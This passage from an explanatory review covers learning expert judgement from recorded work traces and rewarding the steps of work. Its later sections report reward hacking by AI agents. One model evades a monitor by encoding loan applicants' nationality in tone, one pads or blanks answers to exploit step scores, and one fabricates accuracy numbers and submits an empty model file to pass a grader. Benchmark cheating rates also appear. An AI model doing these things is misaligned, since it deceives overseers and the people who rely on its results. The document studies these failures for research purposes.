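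Reintjes and colleagues list things that a screen recording may not reveal. The video highlighted mouse clicks but had no keyboard log, so it might not show a shortcut, text typed out of view or a change in which window received the typing. A message might disappear too quickly to notice. The expert might also rely on assumptions that are shared across the field but do not appear on the screen. For example, a recording of the accountant approving an invoice in March would not show that she would have used a different form after the end of the financial year.

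The researchers don't trace particular failures to particular omissions. The lost tasks are evidence that one recording was a poor source of instructions, but it's unclear how much of the loss came from missing expertise and how much from missing keystrokes. Gemini also had an easier job than a system learning from ordinary work would have. The researchers supplied the values to enter and the form of the answer, and used checking programs to determine what counted as correct, so the recording only had to provide the steps.

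The opposite results are less surprising given what each group asked the experts to explain. Someone who enters patients into a dental program every day can list the steps, and one successful recording shows no exceptions to them. Tutors find it harder to say how they choose their words, and their replies to hundreds of mistakes were available to compare. Neither experiment is a strong test of judgment. LegacyWorld has objective results but mostly tests procedure. The tutoring experiment involves more judgment, but its largest gains were in politeness.

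### What a fuller record adds

Another way to look for tacit knowledge is to add one kind of information to the record and measure what a model gains. Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, compared finished programs with the versions that led up to them. They used 3.8 million traces that students made between 2015 and 2024 on Pencil Code, a free website for learning to program through activities such as drawing pictures and composing music. Each trace contains every version that a student ran, in order, with the time of each run.

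The researchers trained one small language model on the full traces, another on only the last program in each trace, and a third on artificial traces, constructed from the finished program as if the student had built it up by adding lines. Each model also received a code identifying each student, so that it could learn individual habits.

Training on the traces somewhat improved predictions of finished programs. In a version of the experiment with a larger model, the model trained on traces got no more text than the one trained on final programs, but its predictions were still closer to what students wrote, with a similarity score of 0.284 against 0.262. For students who were not in the training data, the scores were 0.276 and 0.246.

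The difference was clearer for how students worked. Using what the trace model had learned about a student, the researchers could predict how many attempts she made and how often she tended to move away from her eventual solution before coming back to it. Their predictions were less accurate when they used the model trained only on finished programs. If the same holds for accountants, their logs would reveal habits that their finished decisions do not, such as frequently changing a cost code and changing it back.

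The traces also helped the model to repair mistakes. Ross and colleagues had it continue students' work from programs that had crashed. It reached a program that ran in 60% to 64% of cases, against 39% to 45% for the model trained on artificial traces. The comparison was a little unfair because the artificial traces never deleted anything, but a model trained on artificial traces that added and deleted lines at random still reached only 40% or 41%. The researchers think this last model had no way to learn which parts of a program people tend to get wrong.

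This is good evidence that a sequence of edits contains knowledge that the finished work lacks, but weaker evidence about expertise. Students often run broken programs, so their traces contain many repairs. An experienced programmer makes fewer mistakes that crash the program, and more of her skill may lie in choosing an approach before she types anything. The success rates also measure only whether a program ran, not whether it drew the right picture.

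Two other results bear on whether the model had learned judgment or habit. The researchers replaced a struggling student's code with that of a very active student who rarely backtracked. The repaired programs were then more likely to run, but less like what the original student went on to write. Predicting a person and doing the task well are different goals, so a developer who trains a model for one may lose some of the other.

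The models also did badly on assignments with new titles, where similarity scores fell to 0.059 for the larger trace model and 0.042 for the model trained on finished programs. Titles often give little idea of what the student meant to make, which explains part of the fall. Still, an expert's judgment matters most in unfamiliar cases, and the traces helped the models little there.

In *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded eight pathologists at Stanford and tested the results against diagnoses. The pathologists examined 137 digital slides of lymph nodes from patients with bowel cancer, looking for signs that the cancer had spread. A slide is far too large to view in full detail at once, so pathologists start with an overview and zoom in on suspicious areas. The viewing software logged where they moved on the slide about ten times a second. The researchers reduced this log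 to a list of the regions each pathologist had examined, each labelled as a broad look or a quick close-up.

The logs did not record why the pathologist had looked at each region, so a model that can interpret images drafted an explanation of why and described what was visible. Two pathologists then accepted, corrected or rejected the drafts, leaving more than 80% unchanged. Approving a draft took about 10 to 12 seconds. That may be enough time to judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but the reviewers were approving reconstructed reasons, with no record of what the original pathologist had been thinking.

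In the resulting agent, a component trained on the recorded movements picks the regions to examine, and a general-purpose image model then describes each region and reaches a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues report that the agent was 75.4% accurate on the Stanford task, compared with 57.8% for OpenAI's o3. They also report that 84.5% of the slides it flagged as cancerous really were (its precision) and that it flagged 100% of the cancerous slides (its recall).

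Those three figures can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no answers. If the agent missed no cancer, its only errors were false alarms. Accuracy then can't be lower than the 84.5% precision, because it includes the same errors but also the slides the agent correctly cleared. Wang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to an imbalance between positive and negative slides, but that doesn't explain it. The size of the improvement over o3 is therefore uncertain.

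A better comparison keeps the image model the same and adds the learned choice of regions. Across several models, this raised precision by 11.8% and recall by 17.9% on average. The agent also kept much of its ability on 1,245 slides from Sweden, made with different scanners. Its accuracy on those slides was 69.4% and its recall was 97.6%. Its precision was 62.9%, compared with 23.5% for the next-best model.

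The agent seems to have learned where to look from the recordings. Reversing or shuffling the order of the regions barely changed the results, so the agent gained little from the order in which the pathologists had reached their conclusions. Its recall improved as the researchers let it examine more regions. The written reasons are a less likely source of the improvement, because the part that picks regions learned from the movements, and the image model wrote its own description of each region.

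Knowing where to look is part of a pathologist's skill. Dawes described doctors who could see what mattered in a biopsy but were poor at combining what they saw. This agent suits such experts because it relies on people for where to look and on a model to combine the findings. According to *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* (2026), studies of radiologists have found that diagnostic errors often come from failing to find an abnormality or failing to recognise it. Recorded movements could help with finding it, but they contain much less about how an expert recognises cancer once she is looking at it.

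Recordings also contain the expert's wasted effort. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* (2024) warns that a model trained to reproduce where pathologists look will also reproduce their attention to distracting or misleading areas. The pathologists in the Stanford recordings ranged from residents still in training to senior doctors. The main results pool everyone together, so they don't show whether the senior doctors' movements were more useful than the others'.

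Of these experiments, Pathology-CoT gives the best evidence that an expert's trace carries tacit knowledge. The slides have known diagnoses, the skill is hard to describe, and the improvement appears when only the choice of regions changes. But the case is favourable because everything the pathologist used to decide where to zoom in was on the slide. A similar record for the accountant would show which invoices and clauses she examined, but not her phone call.

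### What people say while they decide

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested what a think-aloud record adds to a record of behaviour. Seventy-two people each made 19 choices between two gambles, saying their thoughts aloud before choosing. A language model then looked for a formula that would explain each person's choices. It proposed formulas as short computer programs, saw how well the best one so far predicted the person's choices, and tried to improve on it. The model had only the choices in one condition, and also had what the person had said in the other.

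The researchers withheld ten of each person's choices from the model and used them to score the formulas. Formulas that drew on the spoken thoughts fitted these choices better for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The test wasn't fully independent, because the search used the same ten choices to select its best formula. But it did so in both conditions, so this doesn't obviously favour the spoken thoughts.

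Adding speech also changed the type of formula for 50 of the 72 participants (69.4%). Xie and colleagues distinguish three types. In the first, a person combines the amounts and probabilities of each gamble into an overall value, then compares the two values. In the second, the person works directly from the differences between the gambles. In the third, the person follows rules, such as taking the safer option whenever a large loss is possible. Of the participants whose choices alone had suggested the second type, 57% moved to the first when the model also received their speech.

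This is expected from the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, especially as each search used only nine of the person's choices. The accountant's remark "I've never seen them charge for this, I'd better ask" could rule out some explanations that more clicks would not.

Some of the changes in type may have been due to chance. The researchers ran each search ten times on the same data and kept the best formula, but they don't report how often the repeated searches produced different types for the same person. Without that figure, we can't attribute the whole 69.4% to speech. The three types are also more alike than their labels suggest, because formulas that organise the arithmetic differently can still predict nearly the same choices.

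The participants weren't experts, and choosing between gambles requires no professional knowledge. Xie and colleagues measured how well a formula predicted each person's choices, not whether those choices were good. The experiment is still relevant to work traces because it tests a step that developers usually skip, which is collecting people's own words. An accountant's own words would provide evidence about her in particular, while a reconstructed rationale doesn't.

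People's reports can still be wrong or incomplete. Polanyi thought focusing on the details of a skill could disrupt it, and an accountant who talks through an invoice may work more slowly or more carefully than usual. A developer could check for this by having her handle similar invoices in silence and comparing the decisions. The more important test is whether a model trained on her words makes better decisions on new invoices. Xie and colleagues didn't run this test because gambles of this kind have no agreed right answer.

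### Predicting the next click

Many projects that record computer use measure success by how well a model predicts what the person did next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks. A model wrote about 360,000 short captions, each describing roughly 15 seconds of one person's activity. The researchers call this recording and labelling system NAPsack.

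They then trained a separate predictor for each person. Each predictor took the last 16 captions, wrote out its reasoning about what the person was doing, used that reasoning to search its notes on the person's past behaviour, and predicted the next eight actions. Training rewarded predictions that another model rated as close to what happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictors averaged 0.38 in the final week. A model trained by ordinary imitation of the same captions scored 0.21, and Gemini given examples of the person's past behaviour scored 0.27.

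A score of 0.5 means roughly that the prediction contains the same main actions, with some details or steps out of place. The predictors reached this score 17.1% of the time, and 26% of the time when they were most confident. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a person could do thousands of things at any moment, so this is a considerable achievement. The captions are also imperfect. In a separate test on computer recordings, captions made without a log of clicks and keys scored only 0.60 against descriptions written by people.

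But the score has little to do with whether the actions were sensible. In one of the paper's examples, a user snoozes an alarm three times, and the predictor does well if it predicts another snooze. If a person always puts off answering difficult emails, a good predictor has to predict the delay. That could be useful in an assistant that offers help at the right moment, but a system meant to take over an expert's work would reproduce her bad habits along with her skill.

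*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used recordings that were closer to professional work. The researchers recorded about 55 hours of people using 87 programs, including drawing, engineering and accounting software, for around 10,000 tasks that the participants designed themselves. The tasks average about 20 seconds each, which leaves little time for deliberation. The researchers acknowledge that a log captures what a person did but not why, and they had Claude write the explanations, at almost 500 words a step.

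Two existing OpenCUA agents were tested on the recordings. At each step, the agent received the goal, the current screen and the person's last five actions, and had to predict the next one. The larger agent placed 37.7% of its clicks within 50 pixels of the person's, and the smaller one 16.5%. Distance on the screen is a crude measure, because a click 30 pixels away may land on the right button while one 10 pixels away hits its neighbour. When people judged 576 of the larger agent's steps, they accepted 57.6%. The larger agent chose the right kind of action in 85.9% of steps but often aimed it at the wrong place.

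Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach models the taste and judgment of designers. For *FIGMATRACE*, they hired people with at least two years' experience of Figma, a program for designing websites and apps, and recorded more than 200 hours of their work on 126 tasks. Some tasks had fairly definite answers, such as copying a page exactly. Others, such as turning a sketch into a finished design, left more to the designer.

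About 95% of the logged actions were mouse movements, which the researchers filtered out except for deliberate pauses over an item. They also dropped actions that changed almost nothing on the screen. This filtering makes training much easier, but it may also remove signs of expert judgement, since a designer who spends a minute comparing two shades of blue may change nothing on the screen until she chooses one. The models learned from the remaining actions without any explanations.

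After training, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 82.7% to 99.1% on a test of following instructions on Android phones, and from 44.0% to 53.7% on tasks that involve several phone apps. These tests measure whether the model clicks in the right place. Deshpande and colleagues examined the successes and found that the model had become better at choosing the right button and giving its position in the correct format. They didn't have anyone judge whether it now produced better designs.

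The same model's score fell from 26.0% to 19.3% on a test in which it had to work towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. Of the other three models trained, two improved on this test and one declined slightly. Deshpande and colleagues also noticed that the model now sometimes clicked the same spot twice instead of moving on, and that it now favoured the middle of the screen, where a Figma user's design usually is. It had apparently learned some surface features of the recordings and applied them in programs where they did harm.

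Accurate click prediction is weak evidence of judgment, mainly because so few clicks depend on judgment. Suppose an accountant handles 100 invoices with 12 clicks each, rejects 10 of them, and uses her judgment only in the final click, where she approves or rejects the invoice. A model that predicts every routine click correctly but approves every invoice would get 1,190 of the 1,200 clicks right, an accuracy of over 99%, while missing all 10 invoices she rejected.

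A click can also differ from the expert's and be just as good. For example, an agent might open the purchase order before the supplier's record instead of after it. A model even scores a point for copying the expert's mistake. In tests like the one in CUA-Suite, the earlier steps come from the person, who may already have done the difficult part. Once the accountant has opened two older invoices and stopped for four minutes, predicting a rejection is easier than deciding on one would have been.

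A model may correctly identify what someone is doing without identifying why. Verma and Counts (2026), in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*, gave GPT-4o lists of clicks and typed text from 2,022 web tasks and had it describe each task. In 86% of cases, its description was closer to the correct task than to any of the others. When the task was to find the cheapest car, it inferred that the user wanted to find a car while sorting by lowest price. A similar description of the accountant's log might be "review and reject an invoice", which is accurate but leaves out everything that made the decision difficult.

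### A stronger experiment

A stronger test would focus on the few decisions that require judgment. A firm could start with old invoices whose correct treatment later became clear through an audit or a site visit. Researchers could then score decisions against that treatment, even where the original accountant was wrong.

The test invoices should come in pairs. In some pairs, the two screens would look almost the same but call for different decisions, because the work had been done in only one case. In others, the screens would look very different but raise the same concern. A model that had learned to react to the words "site preparation" would fail on both kinds. The agent should also be able to request a document or question a simulated site manager, with a small penalty for each request or question. Researchers could then see whether it asks when the papers aren't enough, and whether it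 also asks unnecessarily.

They would train copies of the same model on different records of the same past invoices, and keep everything else equal.

| What the model learns from | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| No records from the firm | How much the model already knows about invoices |
| Final decisions only | Whether the firm's past decisions help |
| Decisions and the steps leading to them | Whether the recorded steps add anything |
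| Steps with reasons written afterwards by a model | Whether better performance comes from the model that wrote the reasons |
| Steps with the accountants' own spoken reasons | Whether the accountants' words add something the steps lack |
| Steps recorded from trainees | Whether it matters that the people were experts |

The last comparison deserves more attention because, given Dawes's results with random weights, an improvement over an untrained model doesn't prove that expertise was the cause. If traces from trainees work just as well as those from experts, the model has probably learned how to operate the firm's software.

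Some of the test invoices should come from a different firm, or from after a change in the rules. Researchers would need a few hundred in all. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% takes about 290 cases per model if the models are tested on separate sets, and often fewer if they are tested on the same set. A large company might have to search years of records to find that many difficult invoices with known answers. The experts would also have to do some of the work while thinking aloud.

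If the model trained on the accountants' steps made better decisions than the model trained on the trainees' steps, even on invoices from a new firm, familiarity with the software or copied habits could not easily explain the difference. If it made better decisions only on invoices from the original firm, it might have learned that firm's standards, which could still be valuable to the firm. If only the accountants' spoken reasons made a difference, companies that record only clicks and screens would be missing the part of the work they most want to capture.

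## Experiments on rewarding the steps of work, and reward hacking

When developers use a recording to set the standard for rewards, an agent can practise in situations the expert never recorded. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good step, and training pushes the agent towards whatever the scorer rewards, including bad steps rewarded by mistake.

### How a process reward model works

Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 1,560 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the first major mistake, if there was one. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct and the rest incorrect, which gave the model 9,856 labels to learn to predict.

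Developers use such a reward model in two ways. In selection, another model writes many solutions to the same problem (96 in this experiment), and developers use the reward model's scores to choose one. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train the model that writes the solutions. Uesato and colleagues had that model propose 96 versions of each step and kept the one with the highest score before moving to the next step. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions.

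The researchers used problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For comparison, they also trained an outcome reward model, whose labels depended only on whether the final answer was right. They counted how many final answers were wrong and how many of the solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step.

| How the model learned | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
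|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
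| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models that imitated worked solutions got about as many answers right as models rewarded only for answers, but reasoned more soundly. The choice between the two reward models mattered much less. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, perhaps because wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer in simple arithmetic. The figures for faulty steps are rough, since they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a fault, and 22.8% if one was enough.

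Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder, competition-style problems. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, their process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the public step labels from Lightman and colleagues' study and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions by a different model. Its choices were right for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt.

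Mathematics suits this method because anyone with enough training can check a step by reading it. Subtracting 2x from both sides of an equation is valid whatever happens next. The accountant's phone call is harder to label, because whether it was a good step depends on what she already knew, how much time or money it took and what else she could have done. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models is still concentrated in formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of a single action by an agent "is not clear-cut", and that developers have to estimate it from the outcome.

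*MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual way of making that estimate. A model continues the work many times from the same point, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right outcome. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, each starting just after the accountant opened the older invoices. If 12 reach the right decision, opening the invoices scores 0.75. This method requires knowing the right decision, so the step scores are only as reliable as the check on the outcome. The score also depends on the model that continues the work. If that model can't interpret the older invoices, opening them will look useless.

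*VersaPRM* (2025) includes labelling rules for other subjects. A good step must be correct, appropriate and easy to verify, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. The verification rule may be sensible for exam questions, but it would penalise the accountant's phone call, which nobody could verify from the file.

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies step scores to medical notes written by a language model. In one example, a line about ibuprofen, a heat wrap and a neck brace scored 0.0067 because the model had invented some of the treatment. A reviewer can check such a line against what happened at the appointment. The score therefore measures whether the note is accurate, but an accurate note could still record a poor choice of treatment.

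### Rewarding steps that resemble an expert's

A developer can avoid labelling steps by using the expert's own next step as the standard. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cut each expert solution into steps. They gave a model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, had it reason privately, and then had it produce the next step. The reward is

R = 2M/T

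where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's step, and M is the length of the text they share. To find M, a program looks for the longest run that appears in both steps, then searches for further matches on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and a step in the wrong format scores −1. The private reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so the model can arrive at the expert's step in its own way.

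Rewarding a model for similarity to an expert's work helps most with problems that the model always fails. The model learns nothing from these problems when only right answers earn a reward, but partial credit for similarity gives some failed attempts higher scores than others.

The "experts" in these experiments were stronger AI models. For mathematics, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from solutions that DeepSeek R1 had written to 1,000 hard problems. The table shows the small model's average score on four sets of competition-level problems.

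| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.6 |
| Imitation of the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for final answers | 24.5 |
| Reward for similar steps | 27.6 |
| Reward for similar steps, then for final answers | 28.3 |

Imitation made the model much worse. Similarity rewards made it slightly better, but the gain depended on a filter that discarded examples on which all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without the filter, the average was 24.7, almost exactly the model's starting score. Some of the tests are also very short. On one 30-question competition exam, the model went from four right answers to five.

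The results were stronger for software repair. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps. When the researchers told the trained model which files to change, it fixed 14.8% of real software faults, up from 5.8% before training. A model that had learned by imitation fixed 8.4%. When the models had to find the files themselves, the trained model fixed 8.6%, up from 3.2%, and the imitation model fixed 4.2%. The imitation model had learned from a different set of repairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

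A similarity reward based on the accountant's recording would penalise valid alternatives. The accountant opened the supplier's record before the purchase order, so an agent that opened them in the opposite order would lose reward at both steps.

The reward can also be high for a step that gets the decision wrong. Suppose the expert's step is "Reject the invoice for site preparation", and the program compares whole words. An agent that writes "Approve the invoice for site preparation" shares five words with the expert, out of twelve in the two sentences combined, and scores 2 × 5/12, or 0.83. An agent that writes "Send this bill back to the supplier" makes the same decision as the expert but shares only the word "the", and scores 2 × 1/13, or 0.15. A fixed format for commands would remove differences in wording, but it would not help the program identify which of the accountant's clicks mattered.

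*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit a similarity reward. The researchers rewarded the model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. At first they measured how many of the human points it covered, and it learned to write too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised its similarity reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition first.

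Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs expert work that divides cleanly into steps, and may work less well on tasks that call for "holistic intuition". Their model also always starts from the expert's earlier steps, so, like a behavioural clone, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

### How models exploit step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, then dropped them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three reasons in *DeepSeek-R1*. General reasoning is hard to divide into small steps. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow at scale. Finally, they thought that using a model to score the steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer to prevent it takes more computing power and complicates training.

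Guo and colleagues still found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers. Selection is less likely to exploit flaws in the scorer, because it chooses from a limited number of answers that the model would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model changes to produce more of whatever scores well, so a rare flaw in the scorer can become the model's usual behaviour. They gave no measurements of the failure and said it didn't prove that the approach can't work.

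Cheng and colleagues did measure it and traced much of the problem to how training combines the scores. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, often giving distant ones less weight, so an agent can increase its reward by adding steps.

Suppose an agent handles an invoice in three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where the last step is a bad decision to approve the invoice. The agent could add five filler steps worth 0.8 each, such as reopening documents it has already read, or it could stop before making the decision.

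| Steps | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus five filler steps at 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.9, with no decision | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The filler triples the sum of the step scores without improving the decision. The minimum stays at 0.2, and the product, which Lightman and colleagues used to score whole solutions, falls. But these last two measures both reward the agent for leaving out the difficult step.

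Both kinds of failure appeared when Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model had learned to write preliminary thinking that scored well without going on to solve the problem. After 80 updates, its average score on five tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the average rose to 49.3. At update 270, the step reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores text in order, with no information about whether more will follow, so it scored these replies as harmless opening steps. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

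Adding some checked answers kept training stable. The researchers supplied the right answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and combined the two kinds of reward. The resulting model averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for a model trained only on checked answers. Almost all of the gain came from one 40-question test. On the other four tests, the three versions (step scores, checked answers and both) averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The stability is therefore better evidence for combining the rewards than the final score is.

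A firm could try something similar by auditing a tenth of an agent's invoice decisions and using step scores for the rest, but the audits would have to be accurate. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the answer-checker accepted some long and highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Step rewards as a safety measure

Some researchers favour process supervision because they think it is safer, even if it doesn't improve performance. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can easily filter out wrong answers, but not right answers that a model reached by bad reasoning. A model rewarded only for results may also find strategies that people can't understand, including deceptive ones, whereas process supervision requires people to understand each step in order to approve it.

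*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea, focusing on reward hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless. For example, an agent might write a slightly flattering summary of an invoice to make approval easier later. Scoring each step does not prevent this if training also credits the summary with the reward for the approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximises r(s, a) + E[future rewards]. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the second term and maximises

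rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see the point of.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

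With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. Both versions received the same rewards for each step, so those rewards alone had not prevented the hack. The hack disappeared only when the reward for the decision stopped influencing the rewrite.

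The monitor may not have caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left it out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. The model trained this way earned more reward than the MONA version but did worse on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

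MONA therefore improved real performance in this case, while lowering the measured reward. It would hold back an agent that could otherwise find a good strategy that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. The experiments don't measure how much ability an office agent would lose, and the researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems. Their language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task they told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

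The method also depends on how the overseer judges each step. In a simple grid game, moderately inaccurate approval could still produce good behaviour, although the agent then had to plan further ahead. But approval based on actual results brought the hacking back. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a second, fixed model make the decision, the first model learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the second through the summary's tone.

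A supervisor could meet this condition by approving the accountant's phone call before hearing the answer, on the grounds that a familiar supplier had billed for something new. A reward for resembling an expert's recorded step also doesn't depend on the consequences of the agent's action. But this reward is much stricter than a supervisor, who can approve a sensible step that the accountant didn't take. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an overseer should often judge whether an action looks useful, even if she wouldn't have done it that way herself.

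MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. Similarly, an invoice agent could earn approval by writing a convincing but false note that it had checked the order. The overseer would need another way to detect this, such as comparing the note with a log of the documents the agent had opened.

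### Rewarding only a checked result

The opposite approach is to check only the result. *Qwen-CUA*, for instance, rewards the end state, so any valid route gets credit, including one the accountant didn't take.

Reinforcement learning has been very successful where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, without first having it imitate human solutions, and the model solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions can hold a model back because they often leave out the reflection and checking that would help it learn. Recordings of work may leave these out too.

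But an agent can exploit a weak check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a five-stage task in which an agent had to prepare data, train a predictive model and report its accuracy. The checking program looked only for a model file and a report containing three numbers. One agent, R1-Zero, read the program's code, invented plausible numbers, saved an empty file as the model and passed. Its reasoning described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. A check that an invoice has a decision and a comment attached would be just as easy to satisfy.

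Such shortcuts are especially likely to spread when honest attempts rarely succeed. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write faster code for graphics chips. The weaker models often copied the slow reference code they were supposed to replace. When no honest attempt earns a reward, the copies may be the only examples training can reinforce. A stronger model copied less often, but it found a subtler shortcut, which was to rewrite only the easy parts. This is a particular concern for difficult professional tasks, which are hard to check and may be beyond an agent's ability.

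*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding results also encourages models to try out answers until one fits, because this earns the same reward as working the answer out. The researchers haven't tested this by training models in different ways.

When quality is a matter of judgment, it may be impossible to build a good check. Guo and colleagues had difficulty constructing a reliable reward for writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, they had people write examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. An audit could provide a standard for invoices that doesn't reward the accountant's own mistakes, but only for those the auditors examined.

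### How often agents cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by nine current AI agents in September 2026. In the office task, agents had to prepare documents for a client from supplied material and pass a quality review. The researchers planted review logs that pointed to a competitor's finished work. Finding the logs didn't count as cheating, but reading or copying the competitor's work did. The overall cheating rate also covers nine other kinds of task, including mathematics, software and board games.

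| Agent's model | Office task | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55% | 78% |

These rates describe cheating when a task is hard and a way to cheat is available, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary office work. The office figures also come from a single planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never took it, but it cheated in 62% of its attempts at the mathematics tasks.

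The software that runs a model also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues replaced the makers' own agent software with a general-purpose program, Muse Spark's cheating rate on the office task rose from 45% to 100%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 55% to 40%. Among older models, GPT-5 cheated in 30% of its attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5%. On matched tasks, older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often even when they found one.

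Thaman reported much lower rates for 13 mostly older models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The tasks were multi-step jobs such as processing data and searching logs, with shortcuts meant to resemble those an agent might find in real work. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the gap between their rates isn't evidence of a trend.

Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly from examples. V3 took shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that training by reward increases hacking, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The result gives firms some reason to choose imitation over reward.

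Better-designed tasks reduced reward hacking more reliably than warnings did. Thaman cut the rate of reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, with simple changes such as removing access to the grader's files, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and its AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. A reminder about valid methods lowered that rate by only about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the reminder than without it.

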